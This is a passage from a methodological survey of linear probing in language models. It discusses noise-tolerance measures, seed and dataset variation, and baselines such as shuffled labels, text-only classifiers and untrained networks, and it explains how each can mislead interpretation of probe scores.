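| 20,000 | 94.8 | 10.6 |
| 36,000 | 95.3 | 4.7 |

The raw noise results, which suggest that the model's representation became far more fragile while accuracy stayed flat, don't account for differences in activation size. Activations grew about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones, so Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test after scaling each layer's activations at each checkpoint to the same average size. The critical noise curve was then nearly flat, with values of 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. A harder set of sentences, whose moral meaning depends on context, also gave a nearly flat curve. By this measure, the separation between the classes changed little after accuracy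 levelled off, and the accuracy curve had hidden much less than the raw noise results suggested.

The correction also removed most of an apparent difference between layers. At step 36,000, late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones before scaling, but only about twice as much after it. Even the remaining gap may not reflect a difference in robustness, because scaling equalises the overall size of the activations but not how their variance is spread across directions. Reblitz-Richardson had reported the uncorrected difference between layers as a main finding in the first version of the paper. Reblitz-Richardson writes in the later paper on calibration that the mistake was found in a fresh re-reading after publication, and that the claim of a decline over training had to be withdrawn.

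The corrected paper still recommends raw critical noise for comparisons within a layer, including across checkpoints, but its own results count against using it across checkpoints. Raw critical noise fell in the early, middle and late layers between steps 4,000 and 36,000, but the average decline disappeared after scaling, so activation size must have changed during training as well as differing between layers.

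*Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared OLMo-2 1B with OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through 8 of 64 small subnetworks per layer. Both reached a peak accuracy of 99.0 per cent, or 95 of 96 test texts, but OLMo-2 tolerated 4.2 times as much noise. The combined output of OLMoE's subnetworks was on average 74 times smaller than the output of the corresponding part of OLMo-2. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that raw critical noise, the measure of noise tolerance, acts as a "scale meter" here. The result is relevant to disturbances of a fixed absolute size, but it doesn't show that OLMoE separates moral from neutral sentences less clearly.

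Noise tolerance doesn't show which feature a probe detects, either. A strong shortcut increases the separation, which raises the critical noise. Reblitz-Richardson warns that a probe may appear robust simply because it detects whether a sentence is about a person.

### Equal accuracy after fine-tuning

A more convincing difference in noise tolerance comes from a fine-tuning experiment in the same paper. Reblitz-Richardson took OLMo-2 1B at step 1,000 and fine-tuned separate copies on three kinds of text: fairy tales and fables, repetitive moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and non-moral prose by Darwin. Final peak accuracies were 0.740, 0.750 and 0.750, in that order. Mean critical noise was 7.38, 5.63 and 6.94, so the copy trained on moral statements was the most fragile.

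The probes had approximately equal accuracy, but they were not at a ceiling because they could still improve by 25 points. On 96 test texts, accuracies of 0.740 and 0.750 correspond to 71 and 72 correct answers, and each accuracy has a margin of error of about nine points.

Activations were about 10 per cent smaller in the copy trained on moral statements, which could also have affected this result. The original noise levels were so coarse that most layers never failed within their range. Reblitz-Richardson therefore reran the experiment and calculated the critical noise directly from the probes' scores. It was 2.90 for the moral statements, compared with 4.11 and 4.63 for the other two texts. Scaled for activation size, the values were 1.37, 1.75 and 1.87.

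The difference between the fairy-tale copy and the moral-statement copy was 1.34 before scaling (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.47) and 0.44 after scaling (0.01 to 0.91). The paper concludes that scaling removed about two-thirds of the gap, but most of that reduction is a change of units, because scaling divides every value by an activation size of between 2.2 and 2.5. The copy trained on moral statements tolerated 29 to 37 per cent less noise than the others before scaling and 22 to 27 per cent less afterwards. The effect is therefore less sensitive to scale than the paper suggests, but the evidence for it is weak, because the interval after scaling barely excludes zero and presumably does not include the variation that would come from repeating the fine-tuning with other seeds.

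## Variation across seeds and datasets

### What a seed changes

A probe's accuracy may differ from one run of an experiment to another. Researchers measure this variation by repeating the experiment with several seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in a run. The size of the variation depends on what the seed controls. Researchers usually choose the dataset deliberately, but that choice can change the accuracy more than any seed.

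| What differs between runs | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Data split | The examples that the probe learns from and those that test it |
| Probe initialisation | The probe's final weights, if training stops early or the probe has nonlinear parts |
| The network's own training seed | The hidden states that the probe reads |
| Dataset | The difficulty of the task and the shortcuts that predict the label |

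Initialisation makes no difference to a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, provided that training runs to the end. Such a probe minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. Suppose that two different weight vectors, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both reached the lowest possible total. The cross-entropy loss is convex, so halfway between them it is no higher than the average of its two values. The penalty is strictly lower than its average there, because

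$$\left\lVert \frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\right\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert w_1\rVert^2+\lVert w_2\rVert^2}{2} - \frac{\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert^2}{4}$$

If two different weight vectors both had the lowest total, the point halfway between them would have an even lower one, which is impossible. So there is only one best weight vector, and training reaches it from any starting point.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues explain in *RAPTOR* (2026) that without the penalty, there may be no best weight vector. If a boundary separates the training classes perfectly, doubling the weights always lowers the loss. Training then never converges, and the final weights depend on where it started and when it stopped. Gao and colleagues found perfect separation in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset, so this is the usual situation for probes. A probe with nonlinear parts can also have several local optima, so its final weights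 can depend on initialisation even if training converges.

### Picking the best of many seeds

Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes of each type to detect cyberattack requests, each initialised with a different seed. For each type, they compared the test error of the seed with the lowest validation error to that of the seed with the median validation error. The error is a weighted average of false-positive and false-negative rates. Choosing the best seed reduced test error by a median of 0.003 and a mean of 0.008 across probe types. Changing the type of probe reduced it much more, from 0.064 for a linear probe that averages over tokens to 0.025 for the best alternative. They therefore advise developers to spend more effort on the architecture than on seeds.

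This comparison favours architecture, because they chose the best architecture by test error but the seeds by validation error. The seed with the lowest test error was often much better than the one they chose. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might have led them to a seed closer to the best one.

The best seed's advantage is probably partly luck. If 100 probes were equally good and their measured errors differed only by chance, the best would still look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average. Reporting the best of 100 seeds on the test set is therefore likely to overstate how well the probe will do on new data.

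*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much of the variation between training runs is real. It reports fine-tuning the language model BERT-base 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the paper estimates that this would be only 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. The rest is chance variation in which test examples each run gets right. The 15 per cent of runs that did best on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data.

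A calculation gives almost the same figure. In a normal distribution, the top 15 per cent average 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.24 points here. But only the real differences between runs carry over from one test set to another, and they account for $0.21^2/0.80^2$, or about 7 per cent, of the variance. If validation scores are as noisy as test scores, the expected gain is 7 per cent of 1.24 points, or about 0.09. For BERT-large, the standard deviation was 2.24 points overall and 2.08 points for real differences, so most of the variance was real and choosing a seed by validation should help much more.

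### Small differences within a dataset and large ones outside it

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 11 language models to predict whether an answer to a question was correct. They repeated the experiment with three seeds that changed the data splits. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, the standard deviation of the AUROC across seeds was below 0.02 in 10 of the 11 models. When they applied the probes to other datasets, the standard deviation was about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B.

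With a standard deviation of 0.20, a probe can look useful on one split and appear to rank examples in reverse on another. For Mistral-7B, probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an average AUROC of 0.39 on three other datasets. It is hard to tell from a few splits whether that reversal is real. The standard deviation is itself uncertain, because three values give a poor estimate of it. If the values are normally distributed, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate.

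In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that probe scores varied more between seeds as the training data became less like the test data. Their probes were small neural networks that predicted how reliable Llama-3.1-8B's answers were. They scored the probes by the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if the probe picks out unreliable answers as well as possible, 0 if it does no better than chance, and negative if it does worse. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over five seeds on SciQ, a set of science questions.

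| Training data | Probe on the middle layer | Probe on the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| Other datasets, for the same task and a different one | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.12 |
| Datasets for a different task only | 0.29 ± 0.10 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |

The paper's main results come from a single seed. With that seed, the last-layer probe trained on a different task scored −0.33 on SciQ, which suggests a reversed ranking. The average over five seeds is −0.02, which is chance level.

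Averaging over three datasets reduced the middle-layer probe's standard deviations to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. This is roughly the reduction one would expect if a seed's effects on different datasets were independent and equally large, since 0.10 would then fall to $0.10/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.06. Stacey and colleagues conclude that their single-seed results are reliable. That seems right for the main pattern, in which performance falls as the shift grows and the middle layer transfers better than the last. But many of the methods they compare differ by only a few hundredths under large shifts, so another seed could easily change their order.

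### Why equal scores can hide different probes

Near the ceiling, even large differences in class separation hardly change accuracy, so variation can grow under a shift simply because scores drop. This cannot fully explain the results of Stacey and colleagues, whose scores on familiar data were well below the maximum of 1.

Probes with equal scores can also rely on different features. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on other data, and neither the training nor the usual test determines which one a researcher gets.

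Suppose that, in the earlier two-feature example, the concept and the shortcut both have class means of 3 and −3. One probe gives the concept a weight of 2 and the shortcut a weight of 1, and another probe does the opposite. For a positive example, both have a mean score of $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 3 = 9$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+1^2} = \sqrt{5}$. Both are therefore 99.997 per cent accurate. If the shortcut reverses, the first probe's mean score falls to $6-3=3$ and the second's to $3-6=-3$:

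$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt5}\right) \approx 91\%, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{-3}{\sqrt5}\right) \approx 9\%$$

An ordinary test set of realistic size would not distinguish these two probes. Logistic regression would give the two features equal weight with unlimited data, but when the training set is small and perfectly separable, the few examples nearest the boundary largely determine the weights, so a new data split can change those weights.

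The two weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Real probes can differ by about this much. Gao and colleagues trained probes 20 times on each of 18 combinations of model and dataset, leaving out a random 20 per cent of the training data each time. With a fixed penalty on large weights, the median similarity between the probes' directions was 0.81. Tuning the penalty on validation data raised the median to 0.90. A similarity of 0.8 may be harmless, because the directions may differ only in features that have little effect on new data.

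### Networks trained from different seeds

Training a network with a different seed can change which features it uses. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the final linear classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-out examples from MNLI, the dataset used for training. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples.

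McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset designed to expose superficial strategies, such as assuming that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear there. This assumption fails when the subject and object swap places, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these examples, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent.

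A likely reason the copies agreed on MNLI is that it contains few examples on which the superficial strategy and a better one give different answers. The copies had not reached a ceiling, since they still made mistakes on about 16 per cent of the examples. Weber and colleagues (2018), whom McCoy and colleagues cite, found the same problem in networks that had reached one. They trained 50 networks on an artificial task of replacing symbols. All scored above 99 per cent on ordinary test data, but on the most variable of the new test sets their scores ranged from nearly 0 to over 90 per cent.

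*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes McCoy and colleagues' copies as falling into two groups, one that made some use of syntax and one that treated sentences much like unordered collections of words. Later work found that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low-loss weights separated by a barrier of higher loss. A linear probe with a penalty on its weights has only one optimum, so it cannot split this way. But the split between networks can carry over to the probe, because networks in different basins may give it different hidden states.

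Variation between networks is not always large. McCoy and colleagues' copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. Pretraining from different seeds is a more demanding test, because the networks share no starting weights. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 copies of BERT-base for such comparisons. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to Pythia, a family of models that generate text, and compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

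Linear probes trained for seven tasks, including parts of speech, names and sentiment, had similar scores across seeds. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions was also largely stable. Only two of the 50 runs stood out. Both were at the largest model size and had sudden spikes in training loss.

Models with similar accuracy still often chose different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

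$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of identical answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions. Stable probe scores are therefore good evidence that a property can be decoded from networks trained in this way, but they don't show that those networks behave alike.

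### One average over several datasets

Accuracy often varies much more between datasets than between seeds. Gao and colleagues trained linear probes on six datasets with five random splits each. They chose the layer for each split by validation accuracy. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation, in per cent, for the smallest and largest of their six models.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Difference in points |
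|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (statements about cities) | 99.5 ± 0.5 | 99.9 ± 0.2 | 0.4 |
| STSA (sentiment) | 93.7 ± 0.7 | 94.7 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Common (general claims) | 71.6 ± 0.6 | 74.7 ± 1.4 | 3.0 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 79.0 ± 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 90.9 ± 0.8 | 96.5 ± 0.4 | 5.6 |
| CounterFact (factual statements) | 80.0 ± 0.8 | 90.9 ± 0.7 | 10.9 |
| Mean of all six | 85.0 ± 0.1 | 89.3 ± 0.1 | 4.3 |

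On Cities, a model with 3 billion parameters scores almost as well as one with 70 billion, because both are at the ceiling. On CounterFact, the larger model leads by nearly 11 points. The average difference of 4.3 points describes neither dataset, although the small standard deviations make it look precise. Adding more easy datasets would shrink this average even if the models stayed the same.

Comparisons between probes show the same pattern. For the 70-billion-parameter model, tuning the penalty on large weights barely changed accuracy on Cities, which was 99.9 per cent either way, but raised accuracy on HateXplain from 72.6 to 79.0 per cent.

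Repeating random splits also cannot reveal a problem they all share. In Gao and colleagues' original splits of CounterFact, statements about the same subject could appear in both the training and the test data. Their linear probe was on average 1.94 points more accurate than the nonlinear method xRFM. When they kept all statements about a subject on the same side of the split, the lead fell to 0.01 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.59 to 0.61).

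Accuracy was higher without overlap between the training and test data, although such overlap usually raises scores. Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose from 84.3 to 85.8 per cent for the linear probe and from 82.3 to 85.8 per cent for xRFM. This may be because CounterFact contains both true and false statements about the same subject. A classifier that memorises a subject from a true training statement would tend to misclassify a false test statement about that subject, and a nonlinear classifier such as xRFM may memorise subjects more readily.

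An average over transfer tests can hide reversals. Cho and colleagues left the dataset HaluEval out of their average because its format differs greatly from TruthfulQA's. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the information was present but the TruthfulQA probes used the wrong direction. Leaving HaluEval out is defensible if the average is meant to describe transfer between similar tasks, but a reader who saw only the average would miss the most serious failure.

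Changing the dataset often changes other things too. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, trained probes to detect wrong answers to mathematics problems from two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. In all three models and on both benchmarks, probes trained on the other benchmark had a lower AUROC than probes trained on the same one. But the GSM8K and MATH experiments also differed in the numerical precision of the model's weights and the limit on answer length, so Gulati and Wunder attribute the drop to the combined change, not to the dataset alone.

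### What to report

A probe study should report how many seeds it used and what each seed changed. Running five initialisations of a probe on one data split measures a different source of variation from running one initialisation on five splits, and neither shows how much the results would vary if someone retrained the network. If the seed changes several things at once, the total variation is still useful, but readers can't tell how much each change contributes.

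Readers also need to know what a "±" measures. In their main results, Cho and colleagues give ± values of 0.03 or 0.04 for three of their 11 models, but they report a standard deviation across seeds below 0.02 for all but one model. The larger values presumably measure variation between cross-validation folds, which is usually greater than variation between averages over all folds.

A standard deviation $s$ describes how much single runs differ, whereas a confidence interval describes the uncertainty of their mean. For five seeds with roughly normal scores, the 95 per cent interval is

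$$\bar{x} \pm 2.78\,\frac{s}{\sqrt5} \approx \bar{x} \pm 1.24\,s$$

Across five seeds, Stacey and colleagues' last-layer probe had a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.12 when trained on other datasets. The interval is therefore about −0.07 to 0.23, which is too wide to tell whether the probe does better than chance. Near the ceiling, a study should also report a Wilson interval, which is based on the number of test examples.

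When two probes use the same splits, researchers should calculate the difference between them for each seed and give an interval for the mean difference, as Gao and colleagues did for CounterFact. This removes the variation caused by some splits being easier than others. But random splits of one dataset share many examples, so the interval is usually too narrow for newly collected data.

Researchers should report results for each dataset alongside any average, including results for datasets on which a probe failed. If they chose a seed, they should say which data they used to choose it and report both its score and the median score across seeds.

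## Baselines that show what the score would be anyway

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Researchers can get one by repeating the experiment without the hidden states, without the correct labels or without a trained network. Each baseline can rule out one explanation for a high score, but no single baseline rules out all of them.

### Majority class

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. Beating it rules out only the explanation that a score comes from unequal class sizes, but it can still be hard to beat. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 language models how responsible the characters in short scenarios were, with four possible answers. In scenarios about responsibility for other people's actions, always giving the most common answer matched the human label 60.2 per cent of the time. The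 best language model scored 51.9 per cent, which would look strong if compared only with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

Yu and colleagues also trained probes to predict properties of a character's conduct, such as whether the character acted intentionally. The label was "yes" for 70.8 per cent of the questions, so always answering "yes" would be right equally often. They therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples, which is 50 per cent for any constant answer.

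For tasks that label individual words, a stricter baseline predicts each word's most frequent label in the training data. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that this baseline tagged parts of speech with 89.9 per cent accuracy, with 45 possible tags.

### Shuffled labels

In a shuffled-label baseline, researchers randomly reassign the training labels among the examples and retrain the probe. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this with probes that classified the state of the evidence available to a model as one of three types. Across 13 models, accuracy was 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.33, which is chance, with shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probes depend on meaningful labels and do not simply separate arbitrary classes.

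A higher score with real labels than with shuffled labels does not show that a probe detects the intended property, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the hidden states, including every shortcut. Suppose that every positive prompt ends in a question mark and no negative prompt does. A probe that detects question marks scores 100 per cent with the real labels but only about 50 per cent after shuffling, because about half the prompts with a question mark are then labelled positive. A probe that detected the intended concept would produce the same two scores.

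Shuffled labels can reveal overfitting, because a probe that fits them perfectly in training can only have memorised them. They can also expose some kinds of leakage, where information about the test labels affects the result. Suppose a researcher tests a probe at each of 32 layers on 80 examples and reports the best layer. If the hidden states contain no relevant information, each score has a standard error of 5.6 points around 50 per cent. The best of 32 independent scores would be about 2.1 standard errors above 50 per cent, or 62 per cent. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, would reveal it.

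Duplicates are harder to detect. If the same sentence occurs in the training and test sets, shuffling labels one by one gives the two copies unrelated labels, so memorising the training copy no longer helps with the test copy. Shuffling only the training labels, as Yu and colleagues did, misses duplicates for the same reason. To detect them, a researcher has to give all copies of a sentence the same shuffled label.

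Researchers can also shuffle labels in a way that keeps some shortcuts intact. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed individual token vectors in Pythia-160M for categories of meaning from WordNet, a lexical database. It shuffled labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length, vector size and character type. If 80 per cent of long tokens and 20 per cent of short ones are positive, a probe that detects only length scores 80 per cent both before and after such a shuffle. Accuracy clearly above the shuffled score is therefore evidence that the probe detects more than the matched features. The paper used only 20 shuffles per category, so its p-values could not fall below about 0.048.

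### Text-only classifiers

A text-only baseline gets the same labels as the probe but no hidden states. A common choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF weights, which count words but give less weight to those that occur in many texts. If a word occurs $n$ times in a text and appears in $N_w$ of all $N$ texts, its weight in the basic version is

$$n \log\frac{N}{N_w}$$

so a word that appears in every text has a weight of zero. If this classifier matches the probe, as word counts often nearly did for harmful prompts, the probe's score is no evidence that the hidden states contain more than the wording. If the probe does better, it used something that this particular classifier could not extract. That could still be wording, because a sufficiently strong text classifier can in principle match any probe.

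In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) probed four language models for the level of thinking that a question demands. They used the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that runs from "remember" to "create". Different levels tend to go with different verbs, such as "define" for the lowest and "design" for the highest. On 1,128 questions, the probes reached about 90 per cent accuracy. Logistic regression scored 73 per cent with TF-IDF word weights and 62 per cent with sentence embeddings, which are sentence vectors from a separate network. Chance was 16.7 per cent, so word weights alone were enough for more than three quarters of the probes' improvement over chance.

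The gap of 17 points is evidence that the probes used more than individual words. But the size of the gap depends a lot on the choice of text classifier, and it would have been 28 points against sentence embeddings alone. A language model fine-tuned on the question texts would be a harder baseline to beat. Raimondi and Gabbrielli also checked question length and found no significant difference between levels, though the p-value of 0.053 was barely above the usual 0.05 threshold.

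The comparison is fair only if the text classifier receives the same text as the network. Yu and colleagues found that probes beat a TF-IDF classifier in most layers of three of the five models they tested, but they report no such general advantage for the two smallest models. However, the text classifier received only the scenario, while the language model also received a question naming one character. In one scenario, a general orders a strike without knowing that workers are inside the building, but the platoon leader and the soldier do know. The text classifier receives identical input for all three characters, so it cannot give them different labels for foreknowledge.

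The text classifier also did not receive the reasoning that the model wrote before the probe read its hidden state. This probably mattered less, because probes that read the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, did slightly better on average (73.8 against 71.1 per cent balanced accuracy). A fairer baseline would be a text classifier that receives the question and can connect the name in it to the right part of the story.

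Test data with misleading wording make it easier to tell a probe from a text classifier. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to predict three labels for requests to an AI system with access to external tools: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in an external system. One misleading request asks for a number that it already supplies, but mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which wrongly suggests a need for live data. The table shows joint accuracy, which requires all three labels to be right. Random guessing would give 12.5 per cent.

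| Classifier | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1 | 37.3 |

The probe outperformed these text classifiers on misleading requests, which is good evidence that it used information they could not extract. Its accuracy still fell by 34 points, so it probably relied partly on the same cues as the classifiers. The test also somewhat favours the probe, because language models wrote and screened the requests to contain misleading wording.

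Probes sometimes transfer better than text classifiers, but not always. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published a benchmark in 2026 with nine tasks for methods that analyse a model's written reasoning. For most tasks, they multiplied the accuracy on positive examples by the accuracy on negative ones, so chance is 0.25. One task was to detect whether a model had deferred to an answer attributed to a Stanford professor. On familiar kinds of questions, a linear probe scored 0.66 and a TF-IDF classifier scored 0.65. On questions about everyday physics, the TF-IDF score dropped to 0.40, while the probe's score fell by less.

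In a similar task about deference to a user's opinion, the linear probe scored 0.81 on familiar data. On new data the probes fell to about chance, and TF-IDF dropped the least. Ivanova and colleagues also found a shortcut in this task that a word count would miss. The model's uncertainty about its answer during the reasoning gave an AUROC of 0.83 by itself. A baseline for each suspected shortcut is therefore useful alongside a text classifier.

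A text baseline can also show that a dataset is unsuitable for the question. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, examines probes meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Some studies compare texts from before the model's training cutoff with later ones. Text classifiers with no access to the model can separate these well, because topics and style change over time. Braun notes that an earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.698 on such data, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on other models whose seen and unseen questions came from the same dataset. Braun therefore requires seen and unseen questions that nobody could tell apart from the text alone.

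### The embedding layer

A probe on the token embeddings, before the network's first layer, measures what the tokens provide without any further processing. Suppose that the probe averages over a text of $T$ tokens, in which token $v$ occurs $n_v$ times and has the embedding $e_v$. Apart from the constant, its score is

$$w\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_v n_v e_v \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_v n_v\,(w\cdot e_v)$$

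A linear probe on summed or averaged token embeddings is a word-count classifier that gives token $v$ the weight $w \cdot e_v$. Tokens with similar embeddings get similar weights, so the probe can handle words that were not in its training data. If a probe on a later layer scores higher, the layers in between made the label easier to decode. The network may have computed the concept or some other property of the word combination, such as the format of the prompt.

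If every prompt ends in the same template, this baseline is useless for a probe that reads only the last token, because that token's embedding is always the same. Averaging the embeddings over the whole prompt avoids the problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which standard methods found apparent responses to emotion in the brain of a dead fish. One of the paper's experiments used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the trained layers eventually scored significantly higher than the random ones. The trained layers therefore added some geographical information, or made it easier to read, but much of it was already in the embeddings.

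### An untrained network of the same design

An untrained network has random weights, but it still gives each token its own vector and mixes the vectors of neighbouring tokens. A probe can therefore use its hidden states to identify words and their context. If a probe does equally well on the untrained network, its score on the trained network is not evidence of anything that network learned.

Zhang and Bowman tested this with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word. Besides parts of speech, they used supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines grammatically with its neighbours. Their classifiers had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which made them more flexible than linear probes. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, for the better hidden layer of the untrained network and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

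| Task | Share of the classifier's training data | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100 per cent | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Parts of speech | 10 per cent | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Parts of speech | 1 per cent | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100 per cent | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 10 per cent | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
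| Supertags | 1 per cent | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

The trained network led by only 3 points on parts of speech and 8 on supertags with all the data, but by 20 and 22 points with 1 per cent of it. Zhang and Bowman suggest that a classifier with plenty of data can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags, and that an untrained network is good enough for this. As a check, they trained classifiers to identify neighbouring words from a hidden state, and these did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained networks' advantage at tagging therefore can't come from a more accurate record of the neighbouring words. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's experiment with BERT did not rule out that explanation.

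*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated the comparison with BERT, a transformer. It trained linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews on BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the untrained copies. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, that means at least five of the 100 copies matched or beat BERT on each layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

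BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite these results. The experiment used only 1,000 sentences, and BERT's advantage over untrained copies tended to grow in later layers. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, since much of that information is already available from the tokens.

A related experiment on newer models found a clearer difference between trained and untrained versions. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched hidden states for small groups of dimensions that respond to one kind of token, rather than training probes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B scored 0.60 to 0.68, and the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84. The paper used only one randomly initialized version of each model. It attributes the untrained scores to similarities between token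 embeddings that persist through the random layers.

If a probe scores higher on a trained network than on an untrained one, it has used something the network learned in training, but this may be a better representation of a shortcut. For example, a trained network represents "bomb" and "grenade" as similar, which helps a probe for harmful requests even if the probe detects only alarming words. The comparison also depends on which weights are random. The untrained copies of BERT had random embeddings, so learned word meanings contributed to the trained model's lead. The copies of Pythia kept their trained embeddings, so the comparison isolated the contribution of the layers.

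### Random projections, directions and vectors

In a random projection baseline, researchers multiply each hidden state by a random matrix to get a shorter vector, then train a new probe on it. Yu and colleagues reduced hidden states to 64 numbers this way. Their original probes usually scored higher, but we would expect compression to lower the score whatever the original probes had detected.

Suppose that hidden states have 4,096 dimensions with equal noise in each, and that the class means are $D$ standard deviations apart. A random 64-dimensional subspace retains on average 1/64 of the squared distance between the means, so the separation shrinks to about $D/8$. The accuracy of a probe with a separation of 8 would drop from 99.997 per cent to $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69 per cent, whether the classes differ in the concept or in a shortcut. Real hidden states have unequal noise, so the loss can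 be smaller or larger. Yu and colleagues rightly treat the projection as a test of compression, not as a chance baseline. It rules out the possibility that 64 random combinations would have worked just as well.

A random direction is a baseline that needs no training. Heidari and colleagues found an average AUROC of about 0.5 for such directions, but this is weak evidence against a shortcut. Opposite directions have AUROCs that sum to 1, so they cancel out in the average. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions also typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with any given feature. If the noise is equal in all directions, a shortcut that separates the classes by 8 standard deviations along its own direction would separate them by 0.125 along the random one, which gives an AUROC of about 0.54.

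*Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) trained a control probe on random vectors instead of hidden states. The vectors had the same dimensions and variance as BERT's but no information about the text. Like shuffled labels, this baseline shows what the procedure would score with nothing to detect, but it doesn't rule out any shortcut the real probe might use. The result would be very different if each word kept the same random vector throughout, because classifiers could then memorise the words. They did this with Zhang and Bowman's untrained embeddings, reaching 90.2 per cent accuracy on parts of speech.

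### How a ceiling distorts the gap over a baseline

The higher a baseline scores, the less a probe can improve on it. Reblitz-Richardson required a probe for context-dependent moral meaning to beat a TF-IDF classifier by at least 10 points. No probe could meet this requirement if the classifier scored above 90 per cent.

The share of remaining errors removed takes the available room into account. If the probe's accuracy is $a$ per cent and the baseline's is $b$ per cent, this share is

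$$\frac{a-b}{100-b}$$

For Bloom's taxonomy, the text classifier was 73 per cent accurate and the probe 90 per cent. The text classifier got about 305 of the 1,128 questions wrong and the probe about 113, a reduction of $(90-73)/(100-73)$, or 63 per cent. Cohen's kappa uses the same formula with chance agreement as the baseline.

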